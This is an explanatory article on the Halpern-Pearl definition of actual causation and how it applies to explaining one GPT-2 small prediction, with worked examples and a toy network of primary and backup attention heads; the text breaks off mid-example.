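# Halpern-Pearl actual causation and the explanation of a single model output

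## The question: what caused this one output?

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. Which parts of the network caused that prediction on that run? This is a question about *actual causation*, the relation between two events that both happened when one brought about the other. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential formal definition of this relation in 2001 and updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it. The usual examples are forest fires, elections and broken bottles, but the definition needs only variables and the equations that connect them, and a neural network has both.

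The sentence about Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which used it to study a task called indirect object identification. Two people appear in the sentence, one of them appears again as the giver, and the correct continuation is the recipient's name. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is tiny by current standards at 124 million parameters, but the task has become a standard test case for researchers studying how language models work internally.

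Questions of the same form also arise when the stakes are higher. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) use the example of a bank whose network classifies a loan applicant as high risk from a few facts, such as income and expenses. The applicant wants to know which of those facts caused that classification, and an average over all applicants wouldn't answer this. Strobel and colleagues look for causes among the input features. For the Mary sentence, one can also look for causes among the parts of the network between the input and the prediction.

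### Actual causes and type-level claims

Halpern gives "smoking causes lung cancer" and "printing money causes inflation" as examples of general statements about kinds of event. His example of a statement about one man is that David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer last year. Philosophers have long distinguished the two sorts of statement, calling the first type causality and the second actual (or token) causality. Knowing whether a general statement is true does not settle whether the matching statement about a single case is true, or the reverse. Smoking causes lung cancer, but David's cancer may have come from asbestos. A drug that is harmless to nearly everyone may have killed one patient.

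Type-level claims and claims about a single event also call for different evidence. According to *From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026), statistical regularities across a population support a type-level claim, whereas a claim about a single event, if it can be checked at all, depends on what would have happened to that event under other conditions.

Much of what researchers have learned about the internals of language models is type-level. Wang and colleagues identified 26 components of GPT-2 small that together account for most of the model's performance on the indirect object task, by averaging over many generated sentences with different names, places and objects. The claim that these components matter for the task is like the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. It gives us good reason to suspect that those components caused the output for any one sentence, but it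 doesn't establish that they did.

A later audit of the same model shows how far its performance on particular prompts can depart from its average. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of this kind, and it got 79.7% right. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the seven other objects. When they regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, the failure rate on the keys prompts was still between 75.0% and 93.3%.

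They also found an internal feature (a pattern of activity that a separate tool had extracted from the network) that was on average about 56 times stronger on failed prompts than on successful ones. When they removed it and reran the 45 keys prompts, the number of correct answers fell from three to two. The feature was correlated with failure across the whole set, but it was clearly not the only thing preventing the model from giving the right name on those prompts.

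That 79.7% and the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found over 100,000 examples measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" got a higher score than "John", while Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the name to be the first word the model produced. "Mary outscored John" and "the model predicted Mary" are different facts, and they may have different causes. Anyone who asks for the cause of an output must therefore first choose an *outcome event*, a yes-or-no fact about the output for the explanation to cover. For the Mary sentence, it will be "the model predicted Mary".

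### Structural causal models

Halpern and Pearl define actual causation using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations relating them. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model. Each *endogenous* variable has one equation, which computes its value from other variables. A *context* is a setting of all the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, because they can be computed by working through the equations in order.

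Take a model with one exogenous variable U and three endogenous ones:

- Y = U + 1
- X = U + Y
- Z = 2X

In the context U = 2, Y is 3, X is 5 and Z is 10.

An *intervention* forces a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations alone. If M is the original model, then M<sub>X←0</sub> is the same model with "X = 0" in place of the equation for X. In the example, Z then drops to 0 because it depends on X, while Y stays at 3 and U stays at 2. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, from right to left, so setting X to 0 is not the contradiction it would be in school algebra, where 0 is not 2 + 3. The equations have a direction because causes do, and Halpern warns that an equation for X in terms of U and Y does not give one for Y in terms of X and U.

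This lets the framework handle single cases. To work out what would have happened in this case had X been different, we keep the context, intervene on X and recompute. Much of statistics uses the same models to average over contexts, and Delbianco and colleagues complain that the individual then appears only as an anonymous draw from a distribution. But they grant that fixing the context yields a perfectly good individual effect, which is the outcome for that one unit with X at one value minus its outcome with X at another. Their complaint doesn't apply to Halpern and Pearl's definition, because that definition always applies to a model and one context.

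### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a *transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Mary prompt has 14, counting the comma. For each token position, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the *residual stream*. The stream starts as a representation of the token and its position, and twelve layers add to it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any depth, the sum of the starting values and everything that earlier layers have added.

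Two sorts of component do the adding. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give to each position up to its own, collects information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, so 144 in all. The heads of a layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply sum. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) follows the heads in each layer and transforms the stream at each position separately, without looking at the others. For one position, then, a whole layer amounts to

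z<sub>new</sub> = z<sub>old</sub> + a + m

where z is the residual stream, a is the summed output of the heads and m is the output of the MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable, and the model either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, and in a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

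### The network as a causal model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a language model fits the definition of a structural causal model almost exactly. The input text supplies the exogenous variables, so the context is the prompt. Everything the network computes from the prompt, including the output of each attention head and the logits, is an endogenous variable. The equations are the layers with their trained weights. If the network uses random numbers, as when it samples the next token, the source of randomness is another exogenous variable, and fixing the random seed makes it part of the context. There are no loops, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later tokens.

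A *forward pass* is one run of the network on one prompt, and software can record every intermediate value in it. Intervening on a head means overwriting its output during the run and letting the later layers compute as usual on the changed input.

Researchers don't have to guess at a network's causal model. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph by definition. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that all the low-level causal facts about such a network are, in an obvious sense, already known, but they worry that these facts don't help anyone understand it.

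If each head at each token position counts as one variable, the Mary prompt has 2,016 variables. If each MLP neuron at each position counts as one, it has more than half a million, almost none of them labeled. Mueller and colleagues note that a node in the causal graph can be a neuron, a head, a full layer or some grouping of these. Researchers have to choose, and two who choose differently may name different causes for the same prediction without either being wrong about the network.

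### Seeing the other outcome

Medicine is a useful comparison. When a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient gets better, nobody can go back and withhold the drug to see whether the patient would have got better anyway. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The tutorial *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* illustrates it with a table of hypothetical patients that lists two outcomes for each, one with treatment and one without. For a real patient, doctors see only one of the two. One treated patient in the table ends up healthy but would have stayed sick without treatment, while another is sick and would have been sick either way.

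The standard remedy is to compare groups. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* considers whether low birth weight affects inflammation in adulthood. Nobody can observe the same person with two birth weights, but researchers can estimate an average effect if the groups they compare differ only in birth weight. The result is a type-level claim, and applying it to one person requires further assumptions.

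Anyone who has a network's weights can see what it would have output if one value had been different, by running the same prompt again with that value changed. McGrath and colleagues describe this situation as almost the reverse of most real-world causal analysis, because the investigator knows the causal model "with complete certainty", can read every variable at once and can combine as many interventions as they like.

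People designed theories of actual causation for these conditions. *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, describes such theories as guides for circumstances in which almost everything else is known. One of its clear cases is fault-finding in a machine of known design, where there is a fact of the matter about which component failure led to the wrong output. A trained network fits that description rather well, except that the engineer also knows what each part of the machine is for. The heads of GPT-2 small got their roles in training, and nobody wrote those roles down.

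Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are less confident about single runs. In *Position*, they separate claims about the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts from claims about what the model would have done on one given prompt, and they consider the single-prompt claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Read literally, this seems too strong. If the intervention is to overwrite one head's output with particular numbers, we can check the claim by doing so and running the model. They accept this in their own example of a model that complied with a harmful request, where they say a suitable edit to the activations can show what would have produced a refusal on that forward pass.

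The objection has more force when the variable is a concept. Suppose someone claims that the model would have refused had it represented the request as harmful. Many different edits to the activations might fit that description and produce different results, and it's hard to get evidence that singles out the right one. Researchers can edit a learned feature named "harmfulness" and rerun the model as easily as they can with a head or neuron, but the edit may not change the model's representation of harmfulness.

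### The but-for test

The simplest way to use such runs is the but-for test, which lawyers have long relied on. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have occurred but for A. Halpern defines but-for causes relative to a model and a context. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome event if both occurred in the given context and setting X to some other value x′ by intervention, in the same context, would prevent the outcome event.

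To test whether a head caused the model's prediction on the Mary prompt, we run the model once and record everything. We then run it again on the same prompt, overwrite that head's output, and recompute everything downstream. If the model no longer predicts "Mary", the head's original output was a but-for cause of the prediction. Halpern proves that a but-for cause of this kind is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

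A negative result from one run is much weaker, because the test is whether *any* alternative value would have changed the outcome, and the experimenter has tried only one. The replacement might be a string of zeros, the head's value on another prompt, or the original value with noise added. Mueller and colleagues caution that this choice significantly affects which components turn out to be influential.

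Even when the experimenter tries every alternative value, the test misses the real cause if a backup process would produce the same outcome. In Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and if the first child's rock hadn't shattered it, the second child's would have. Wang and colleagues found similar backups in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. In such cases, removing the real cause doesn't change the outcome, so the test finds no cause.

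## The Halpern-Pearl definition, condition by condition

The but-for test can miss a cause in two kinds of case. In *preemption*, one process produces the outcome and stops a second process that would have produced it. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's can reach it. In *overdetermination*, two or more processes are active at once and each would have been enough to produce the outcome, as when lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a dry forest.

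Preemption matters in court. Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives, and many juries would call fire A the cause even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to run the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. Specifying which variables may be held fixed, and at which values, is the hard part. The original (2001), updated (2005) and modified (2015) versions of the definition have different rules for this, and the modified version is the simplest.

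### The three conditions

In the definition, M is the model, u is the context and φ is the outcome event. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true when we compute the model's values in context u. Square brackets show interventions, so "(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]φ" means that φ is true in that context once we set X to x′. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". X can be one variable or several. If there are several, "X = x" means that each has its own value.

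In Halpern's modified version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3: No smaller set of variables taken from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires both events to have happened. A match that nobody dropped didn't cause the fire.

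AC2 is the counterfactual condition. It holds if the outcome does not occur when we change the candidate to an alternative setting x′, hold the variables in W at their actual values, and recompute everything else. W is the *witness set*, and Halpern calls W, its values and x′ together a *witness*. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, as Chockler and Halpern (2024) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers*.

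AC2 doesn't need to state that x′ differs from x. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) explains that if x′ were the actual value, every variable in the new run would have its actual value, so φ would occur again.

AC3, the minimality condition, excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Suppose someone sneezed and dropped a match, and the match caused a fire. If they had neither dropped the match nor sneezed, there would also have been no fire, but AC3 rules out the pair as a cause because dropping the match is enough on its own.

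It is much easier to show that something is a cause than to show that it isn't. One working witness is enough to accept a candidate, but to reject one we have to rule out every choice of W and every alternative value x′. Only the model's endogenous variables can be candidates. If a model of the fire has no variable for oxygen, oxygen can't be a cause of the fire in that model.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

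The rock-throwing model has five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. ST stands for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws", SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle", BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle" and BS for "the bottle shatters". The context makes both children throw, and the other three equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's rock hits only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. The table shows what actually happened and three runs with interventions.

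| Run | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we only stop Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway, so her throw fails the but-for test. But BH was actually 0, so AC2 lets us hold it at 0 while we stop her throw, and then the bottle doesn't shatter. Suzy's throw therefore satisfies AC2 with the witness set {BH}. It is a cause because the other two conditions also hold. AC1 holds because she did throw and the bottle did shatter, and AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller nonempty subset.

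In the run that establishes this, Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, yet his rock doesn't hit. This isn't what would have happened if Suzy had stayed at home. Halpern and Pearl describe such a setting as the breakdown of some mechanism in the model while the context stays the same. The definition allows this because Billy's rock did nothing to the bottle in the actual events. It would hit only because we removed Suzy's throw, and holding BH at 0 stops that side effect from hiding what her throw did.

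Billy's throw fails the counterfactual test whichever variables we hold fixed. Apart from BT and the outcome itself, the variables are ST, SH and BH, which give eight possible witness sets, counting the empty one. In all eight, SH stays at 1, either because we hold it there or because Suzy still throws, so the bottle shatters whether or not Billy throws.

Billy's throw is also not part of a larger cause. To stop the bottle from shattering, we would also have to change Suzy's throw (ST) or the impact of her rock (SH). Each of those is a cause by itself, so AC3 rejects any larger set that includes it. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) lists {ST} and {SH} as the only causes in this model.

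Suzy's throw can be a cause without changing how or when the outcome happens. The 2005 journal version of *Causes and Explanations* adds Joe to the example, who couldn't drink his favorite chocolate cocktail from that bottle on Tuesday night. Suzy's throw caused this too, even though without it Billy would have broken the bottle and Joe would have missed his cocktail at the same time and in the same way.

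### Why three variables are not enough

A simpler model would have only ST, BT and BS, with the equation BS = ST ∨ BT. If we swap the two children's names, the equation is the same and both children still throw. So any definition that uses only the model and the context has to treat Suzy and Billy alike. Under the original and updated versions, each throw is a cause. Under the modified version, neither throw is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause.

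That verdict would be reasonable if both rocks had hit the bottle at the same moment, and the three-variable model describes that case equally well. But the model doesn't include the fact that Suzy's rock hit and Billy's didn't, which is why we blame Suzy.

Halpern and Pearl consider another way to add this fact. BS could be 0 if the bottle survives, 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it, and 2 if Billy's rock does. This gives the right answer, but they admit that it "borders on cheating", because someone has to know the cause already to assign the value.

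One could similarly object that the arrow from SH to BH may build the answer into the model, since the shattering, not Suzy's hit as such, stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle. The 2005 version addresses this with a model that has separate variables for each moment and the same two rules at every moment. A rock thrown at a given moment hits if the bottle isn't already broken. The bottle is broken at that moment if it was broken before or if a rock hits it then. Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's still isn't, even though no variable records whose rock hit the bottle, so the verdict depends on the order of events and the rules that govern them.

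According to the 2005 version, a model can distinguish two candidate causes only if it has a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. In its example of a shooting with two gunmen, the side where the bullet entered the body shows who fired the fatal shot. A causal model of a language model could easily lack such a variable if it contained only the words of the prompt and the predicted word. However, the network computes many intermediate values that might serve as one.

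### Causes and parts of causes

The forest fire needs three variables: L for lightning, MD for "match dropped" and FF for "forest fire". In the context of interest, lightning strikes and the arsonist drops his match. Halpern considers two equations for the fire:

- "And": FF = L ∧ MD, so the forest burns only if both happen.
- "Or": FF = L ∨ MD, so either is enough.

Under "and", the fire doesn't happen if we take away either the lightning or the match, so each is a separate but-for cause. AC3 rules out the pair as a third cause.

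In the "or" case, the forest still burns if we remove only the lightning, because the match is enough to start the fire. Holding MD at its actual value of 1 doesn't change this, and under the modified version we can't hold it at 0. So the lightning is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is the match. But if we remove both, there is no fire. Since neither change is enough alone, the pair {L, MD} is minimal and satisfies all three conditions. The cause is the lightning and the match together, and each of them is *part of a cause*.

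Two events form a joint cause when we would have to undo both of them to prevent the outcome. The term may suggest two events that were both needed to bring about the outcome, but in that case each is a cause on its own.

Chockler and Halpern give an example with three arsonists. If one match is enough to burn the forest, the cause is the pair when two arsonists drop matches, and all three together when all three do. If the forest needs two matches and exactly two arsonists drop them, each of the two is a cause by himself. So a cause has more members when the processes that produced the outcome are more redundant.

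Joint causes can also overlap. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. The public can watch online and ring a virtual doorbell, or the operator can watch the camera directly. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act.

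Suppose all three failures occur. Restoring the electricity alone wouldn't open the lock, and neither would waking the operator alone. Doing both would, and so would restoring the electricity and getting a member of the public to ring. So there are two joint causes among these three failures. One is the electricity failure together with the operator's failure, and the other is the electricity failure together with the public's.

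A fault tree is an engineering diagram of how failures of parts combine to make a whole system fail. The usual kind has only "and" and "or" gates. Caltais and colleagues found that, under the modified version, what counts as a cause in such a tree depends only on which combinations of basic failures bring the system down, not on how the gates are arranged.

In a fault tree with only "and" and "or" gates, repairing one part never makes another part fail. Holding other variables at their actual values can therefore only keep existing failures in place, so it never helps to reveal a cause. It helped with Suzy because her rock's hit prevents Billy's, so removing her throw lets his rock hit. The backup attention heads in GPT-2 small seem more like Billy's rock than like parts of a fault tree.

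The choice of variables can turn part of a cause into a cause. Halpern adds a variable B to the "or" fire, for "the match starts the fire without lightning". The equations are now B = MD ∧ ¬L and FF = L ∨ B. For every combination of lightning and match, the forest burns in the new model exactly when it burned in the old one. But B is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire. The lightning is therefore a cause in the new model, and the match is no longer part of one. The new equations have the same form as those for the bottle, with lightning in Suzy's place.

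If we instead add three variables, one each for a fire due to the lightning only, the match only and both, then the lightning and the match each become a cause in their own right. Halpern considers this sensitivity desirable. Someone who includes a mechanism in the model presumably cares whether the fire came about through it. That seems fair, but it means that "was the lightning a cause?" has no answer until someone chooses the variables, and a person who disputes the answer may actually disagree with that choice.

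### The original and updated versions

The two earlier versions keep AC1 and AC3 but have a different AC2. They divide the endogenous variables into Z and W, with the candidate cause X in Z. Roughly, Z contains the variables in the process that leads from the cause to the outcome, and W contains the rest. We may set the variables in W to *any* values w, including values they didn't actually have. Halpern and Pearl call such a setting a contingency.

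AC2 then has two clauses, of which the first is the same in both versions:

- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC2(b), original: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.
- AC2(b), updated: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

AC2(a) is a necessity clause, which requires that changing the candidate prevents the outcome under the contingency. AC2(b) is a sufficiency clause. It requires that the outcome occur under the contingency when the candidate is returned to its actual value, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values. The updated version requires this even if we make only some of the changes in W.

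In the "or" fire, these earlier versions let us set MD to 0. There is then a fire with the lightning and no fire without it, so the lightning is a cause and not just part of one. This is closer to how people talk. But under the earlier versions the lightning is also a cause in the "and" fire, whereas the modified version distinguishes the two fires.

Suzy's throw satisfies both clauses if we set BT to 0, because the bottle then shatters exactly when she throws. For Billy's throw, the obvious choice is to set ST to 0. AC2(a) then holds, because the bottle stays intact if neither of them throws. But AC2(b) fails, because when we let Billy throw, keep ST at 0 and restore BH to its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and the bottle doesn't shatter. According to the 2005 version, no other division of the variables satisfies both clauses for Billy's throw either.

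This is also why AC2(b) has to mention subsets of Z. If it only required the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, Billy's throw would pass, because his rock would hit in that situation. His rock didn't actually hit, so the condition must also hold with BH set back to 0, and then the bottle doesn't shatter.

AC2(b) requires only the outcome to stay the same, not every intermediate step. In Halpern and Pearl's example, a machine counts the votes on a measure that needs one vote to pass and gets two. To test whether the first vote is a cause, we set the second vote to "no". The count falls from two to one, but the measure still passes, so the first vote is a cause. If the count had to stay at two, neither vote would be a cause.

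The modified version omits the sufficiency clause because it would be redundant. If every variable in W has its actual value, then setting X to its actual value reproduces what happened, and AC1 already guarantees that φ occurred. Halpern and Pearl had noticed in 2001 that holding variables at their actual values satisfies AC2(b) automatically. They wanted to allow other values because the definition would otherwise miss some causes. Their example was a forest fire with two arsonists, either of whose matches would have been enough. Halpern's later version treats each match in that example as part of a cause.

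### The prisoner

The original version lasted only until Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which it gives a plainly wrong answer. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. With A, B and C for the three people's actions and D for the death, the equation is

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

In the actual case, A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. A's loading the gun shouldn't count as a cause, because nobody fired it.

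Under the original version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the prisoner's death. Suppose W contains B and C, and take the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't (B = 1, C = 0). The prisoner then dies if A loads the gun and lives if A doesn't, so AC2(a) holds. AC2(b) also holds, because the prisoner dies under this contingency when A = 1, and Z contains no other variables to restore to their actual values besides A's action and the death itself.

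In the contingency, B shoots, which he didn't actually do. The updated definition requires that the prisoner still die when A loads the gun and only part of the contingency is carried out. If we set C to 0 and leave B as he actually was, B doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives, even though A loaded the gun. The updated AC2(b) fails, so A's loading is not a cause.

Under the modified version, we can hold variables only at their actual values. C actually fired, and when he fires the prisoner dies whatever A does, so no choice of variables to hold fixed makes the death depend on A.

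| Version | Values allowed for W | Sufficiency clause | Lightning in the "or" fire | A loading the gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | With all of W changed | Cause | Cause |
| Updated (2005) | Any | With any part of W changed | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | Not needed | Part of a cause | Not a cause |

### A paraphrase that makes Billy a cause

The two earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition require both AC2(a) and AC2(b), the sufficiency clause. People often summarize the definition by saying that A caused B if B depends on A under some contingency, which keeps AC2(a) but drops AC2(b) and is wrong for those versions. It would make Billy's throw a cause, because under the contingency that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if Billy throws and not otherwise. Halpern makes this point in presenting the original version.

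The paraphrase is accurate for the modified version if "some contingency" means "with some other variables held at their actual values". Without that restriction, it doesn't distinguish a process that produced the outcome from one that would have produced it if the first had failed. Someone who disables one part of a network and then finds that the output depends on another part has satisfied only the unrestricted paraphrase. The second part may have produced the original output, like Suzy's throw, or may have been only a backup, like Billy's.

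### How the versions are related

Halpern proves that a but-for cause X = x is a cause under all three versions of the definition by taking W to be empty. AC2(a) and the modified AC2 then reduce to the but-for test, which X = x passes by assumption. The sufficiency clauses hold because setting X and any other restored variables to their actual values reproduces the original run. AC3 holds because the cause is a single event.

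Halpern also proves that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified version, it is a cause under the original and updated versions. The proof clarifies what a part of a cause is. Suppose X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> together form a cause under the modified version, with witness set W. Then changing both while holding W at its actual values prevents φ.

The earlier versions allow non-actual values in the contingency, so the change to X<sub>2</sub> can be treated as part of it. AC2(a) then holds for X<sub>1</sub> alone, since the intervention still sets the same variables to the same values.

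AC2(b) requires φ to occur when X<sub>1</sub> is put back to its actual value and X<sub>2</sub> stays changed. If φ did not occur, then changing X<sub>2</sub> alone would prevent φ, with X<sub>1</sub> and W held at their actual values. X<sub>2</sub> would then satisfy the modified AC2 without X<sub>1</sub>, and the pair would violate AC3. So φ must occur. The same argument applies when other variables are also put back to their actual values, because the modified version allows us to hold those too.

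In the updated version, we also check whether φ occurs when we carry out only part of the contingency. If we leave out the change to X<sub>2</sub>, we are only setting variables to their actual values, so φ occurs. If there are more than two members, any partial contingency that prevented φ would reveal a smaller cause, which AC3 rules out in the same way.

In the "or" fire, this is the step from "the lightning and the match are jointly a cause" to "the lightning is a cause, given the contingency that nobody drops a match".

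The converse doesn't hold. A's loading of the gun is a cause under the original version but isn't part of any cause under the modified one. For the updated version, Halpern uses Weslake's example of a lamp with three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are both at −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match.

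Under the updated version, A's position is still a cause. If we move B to 1, the lamp is on because A matches B, but it goes off if A then moves to 0. Under the modified version, we can't move B to a position it wasn't in, so the positions of B and C are causes and A's position is not part of any cause.

The versions also differ in how large a cause can be. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under the original version a cause is always a single event. The 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* claimed the same for the updated definition, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed that this was wrong. Under the modified version, causes made up of several events are common, and Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes.

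Halpern doesn't claim to have found the one right definition, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), he and Rafael Pass leave the choice open by giving a more general definition that takes the set of allowed witnesses as a parameter. Some disputed cases also seem to need a judgment about which contingencies are normal, which the structural equations don't supply.

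The modified version also has an advantage for neural networks. It lets us hold variables fixed only at the values they had in the actual run, and a recorded forward pass already contains all of those values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also adopts the modified version, although earlier probabilistic extensions of actual causation built on the original. From here on, "cause" and "part of a cause" have the meanings given by the modified version unless another version is named.

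## Setting up and running the test on one forward pass

Applying the modified definition to a forward pass takes three choices and then a series of reruns:

1. Fix the outcome event, such as "the model predicted Mary".
2. Choose the variables, meaning the parts of the network that count as separate components.
3. Choose the alternative values that each variable may take.
4. Run the but-for test. Set one candidate to an alternative value, recompute everything after it, and check whether the outcome event still occurs.
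5. If it does, repeat the run while holding other components at their recorded values, trying one witness set after another.
6. Do the same with pairs of candidates, then with larger sets.
7. Check minimality by discarding any set that contains a smaller set that passed.

Strobel and colleagues search for causes among a network's input features this way, and their search order also works for internal components. They test candidate sets from smallest to largest and skip any set that contains a cause they have already found, which accomplishes step 7. They also try the smallest witness sets first, so the first set that works is as small as possible.

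In step 5, only components that come after the candidate are worth holding fixed, because earlier components and other heads in the same layer keep their recorded values anyway. If heads are the only variables, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has no later head to hold fixed, so one run per alternative value is enough to test whether it is a cause by itself.

The search finds no cause when no allowed combination of changes prevents the outcome event. This happened in 18.3% of the 115 runs that Strobel and colleagues' program completed in one experiment on synthetic networks.

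### A toy network

Suppose a network has a primary head P, a later backup head B, and an output Y, which is the lead of "Mary" over "John". The prompt sets P to 3. The other equations are:

- B = 2 if P is below 1.5, and 0 otherwise
- Y = P + B − 1

The model predicts "Mary" if Y is above 0. The outcome event is "the model predicted Mary". For now, the only alternative values are 0 for P and 2 for B.

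| Run | P | B | Y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 3 | 0 | 2 | Mary |
| Set P to 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Mary |
| Set P to 0, hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | not Mary |
| Set B to 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Mary |

When we set P to 0, B switches on and the prediction doesn't change, so P fails the but-for test. If we set P to 0 but hold B at its actual value of 0, the lead drops to −1 and the prediction changes. P = 3 is therefore a cause of the prediction, with witness set {B}. P corresponds to Suzy's throw and B to Billy's rock.

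B = 0 is not a cause, because switching B on only increases the lead. Holding P fixed doesn't change this, since P comes before B. The pair {P, B} fails the minimality check because P alone is already a cause. We don't test Y, because the outcome event is defined in terms of Y.

### Changing one choice at a time

The verdict on P depends on all three choices. The next table shows what happens with other alternative values for P.

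| Alternative value for P | Y when B responds | Y when we hold B at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 |

If the only alternative we allow for P is its average value over many prompts, and that average is 2, then P is not a cause. The lead falls to 1 and B never switches on, so holding B fixed in a witness set changes nothing. This could easily happen if the prompts all come from the same task, because a head that does the same job on most of them has an average value close to its actual one. If P can instead go down to −1, B can't fully compensate, and P passes even the plain but-for test.

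The allowed values matter for B too. B never outputs −2, but if we allowed that value, setting B to −2 would reduce the lead to 0, and B = 0 would count as a cause.

Now suppose we fold B into the output equation instead of treating it as a variable, so that Y = P + 1 if P is below 1.5 and Y = P − 1 otherwise. The network computes the same thing as before. Setting P to 0 still gives Y = 1, but there is no longer anything to hold fixed, so P is not a cause of the prediction, and neither is any other variable in the model.

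Finally, we could keep B as a variable and change the outcome event to "Y is at least 2", which was true in the actual run. Setting P to 0 lowers Y to 1, so P passes the but-for test with no witness set.

These verdicts are consistent because they concern different questions about the same run. But "P caused the prediction" is too incomplete to check. Joshi and colleagues want every interpretability claim to specify the quantity it is about and the class of interventions behind it. For the toy network, a complete claim would be that P = 3 was a cause of "the model predicted Mary", with P, B and Y as the variables, 0 as the alternative value for P, and B held at 0.

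### Two heads that add to one logit

In the toy network, one head responds to the other. Heads can also contribute independently, with their contributions added together, and Halpern has an example with the same arithmetic. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. The fish die, and k kilograms would have been enough to kill them. Which company caused the deaths if k is 120, 80 or 50?

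We can replace the companies with two heads that add 100 and 60 units to the logit for "Mary", and assume the model predicts "Mary" if the total is at least k. Each head's alternative value is 0.

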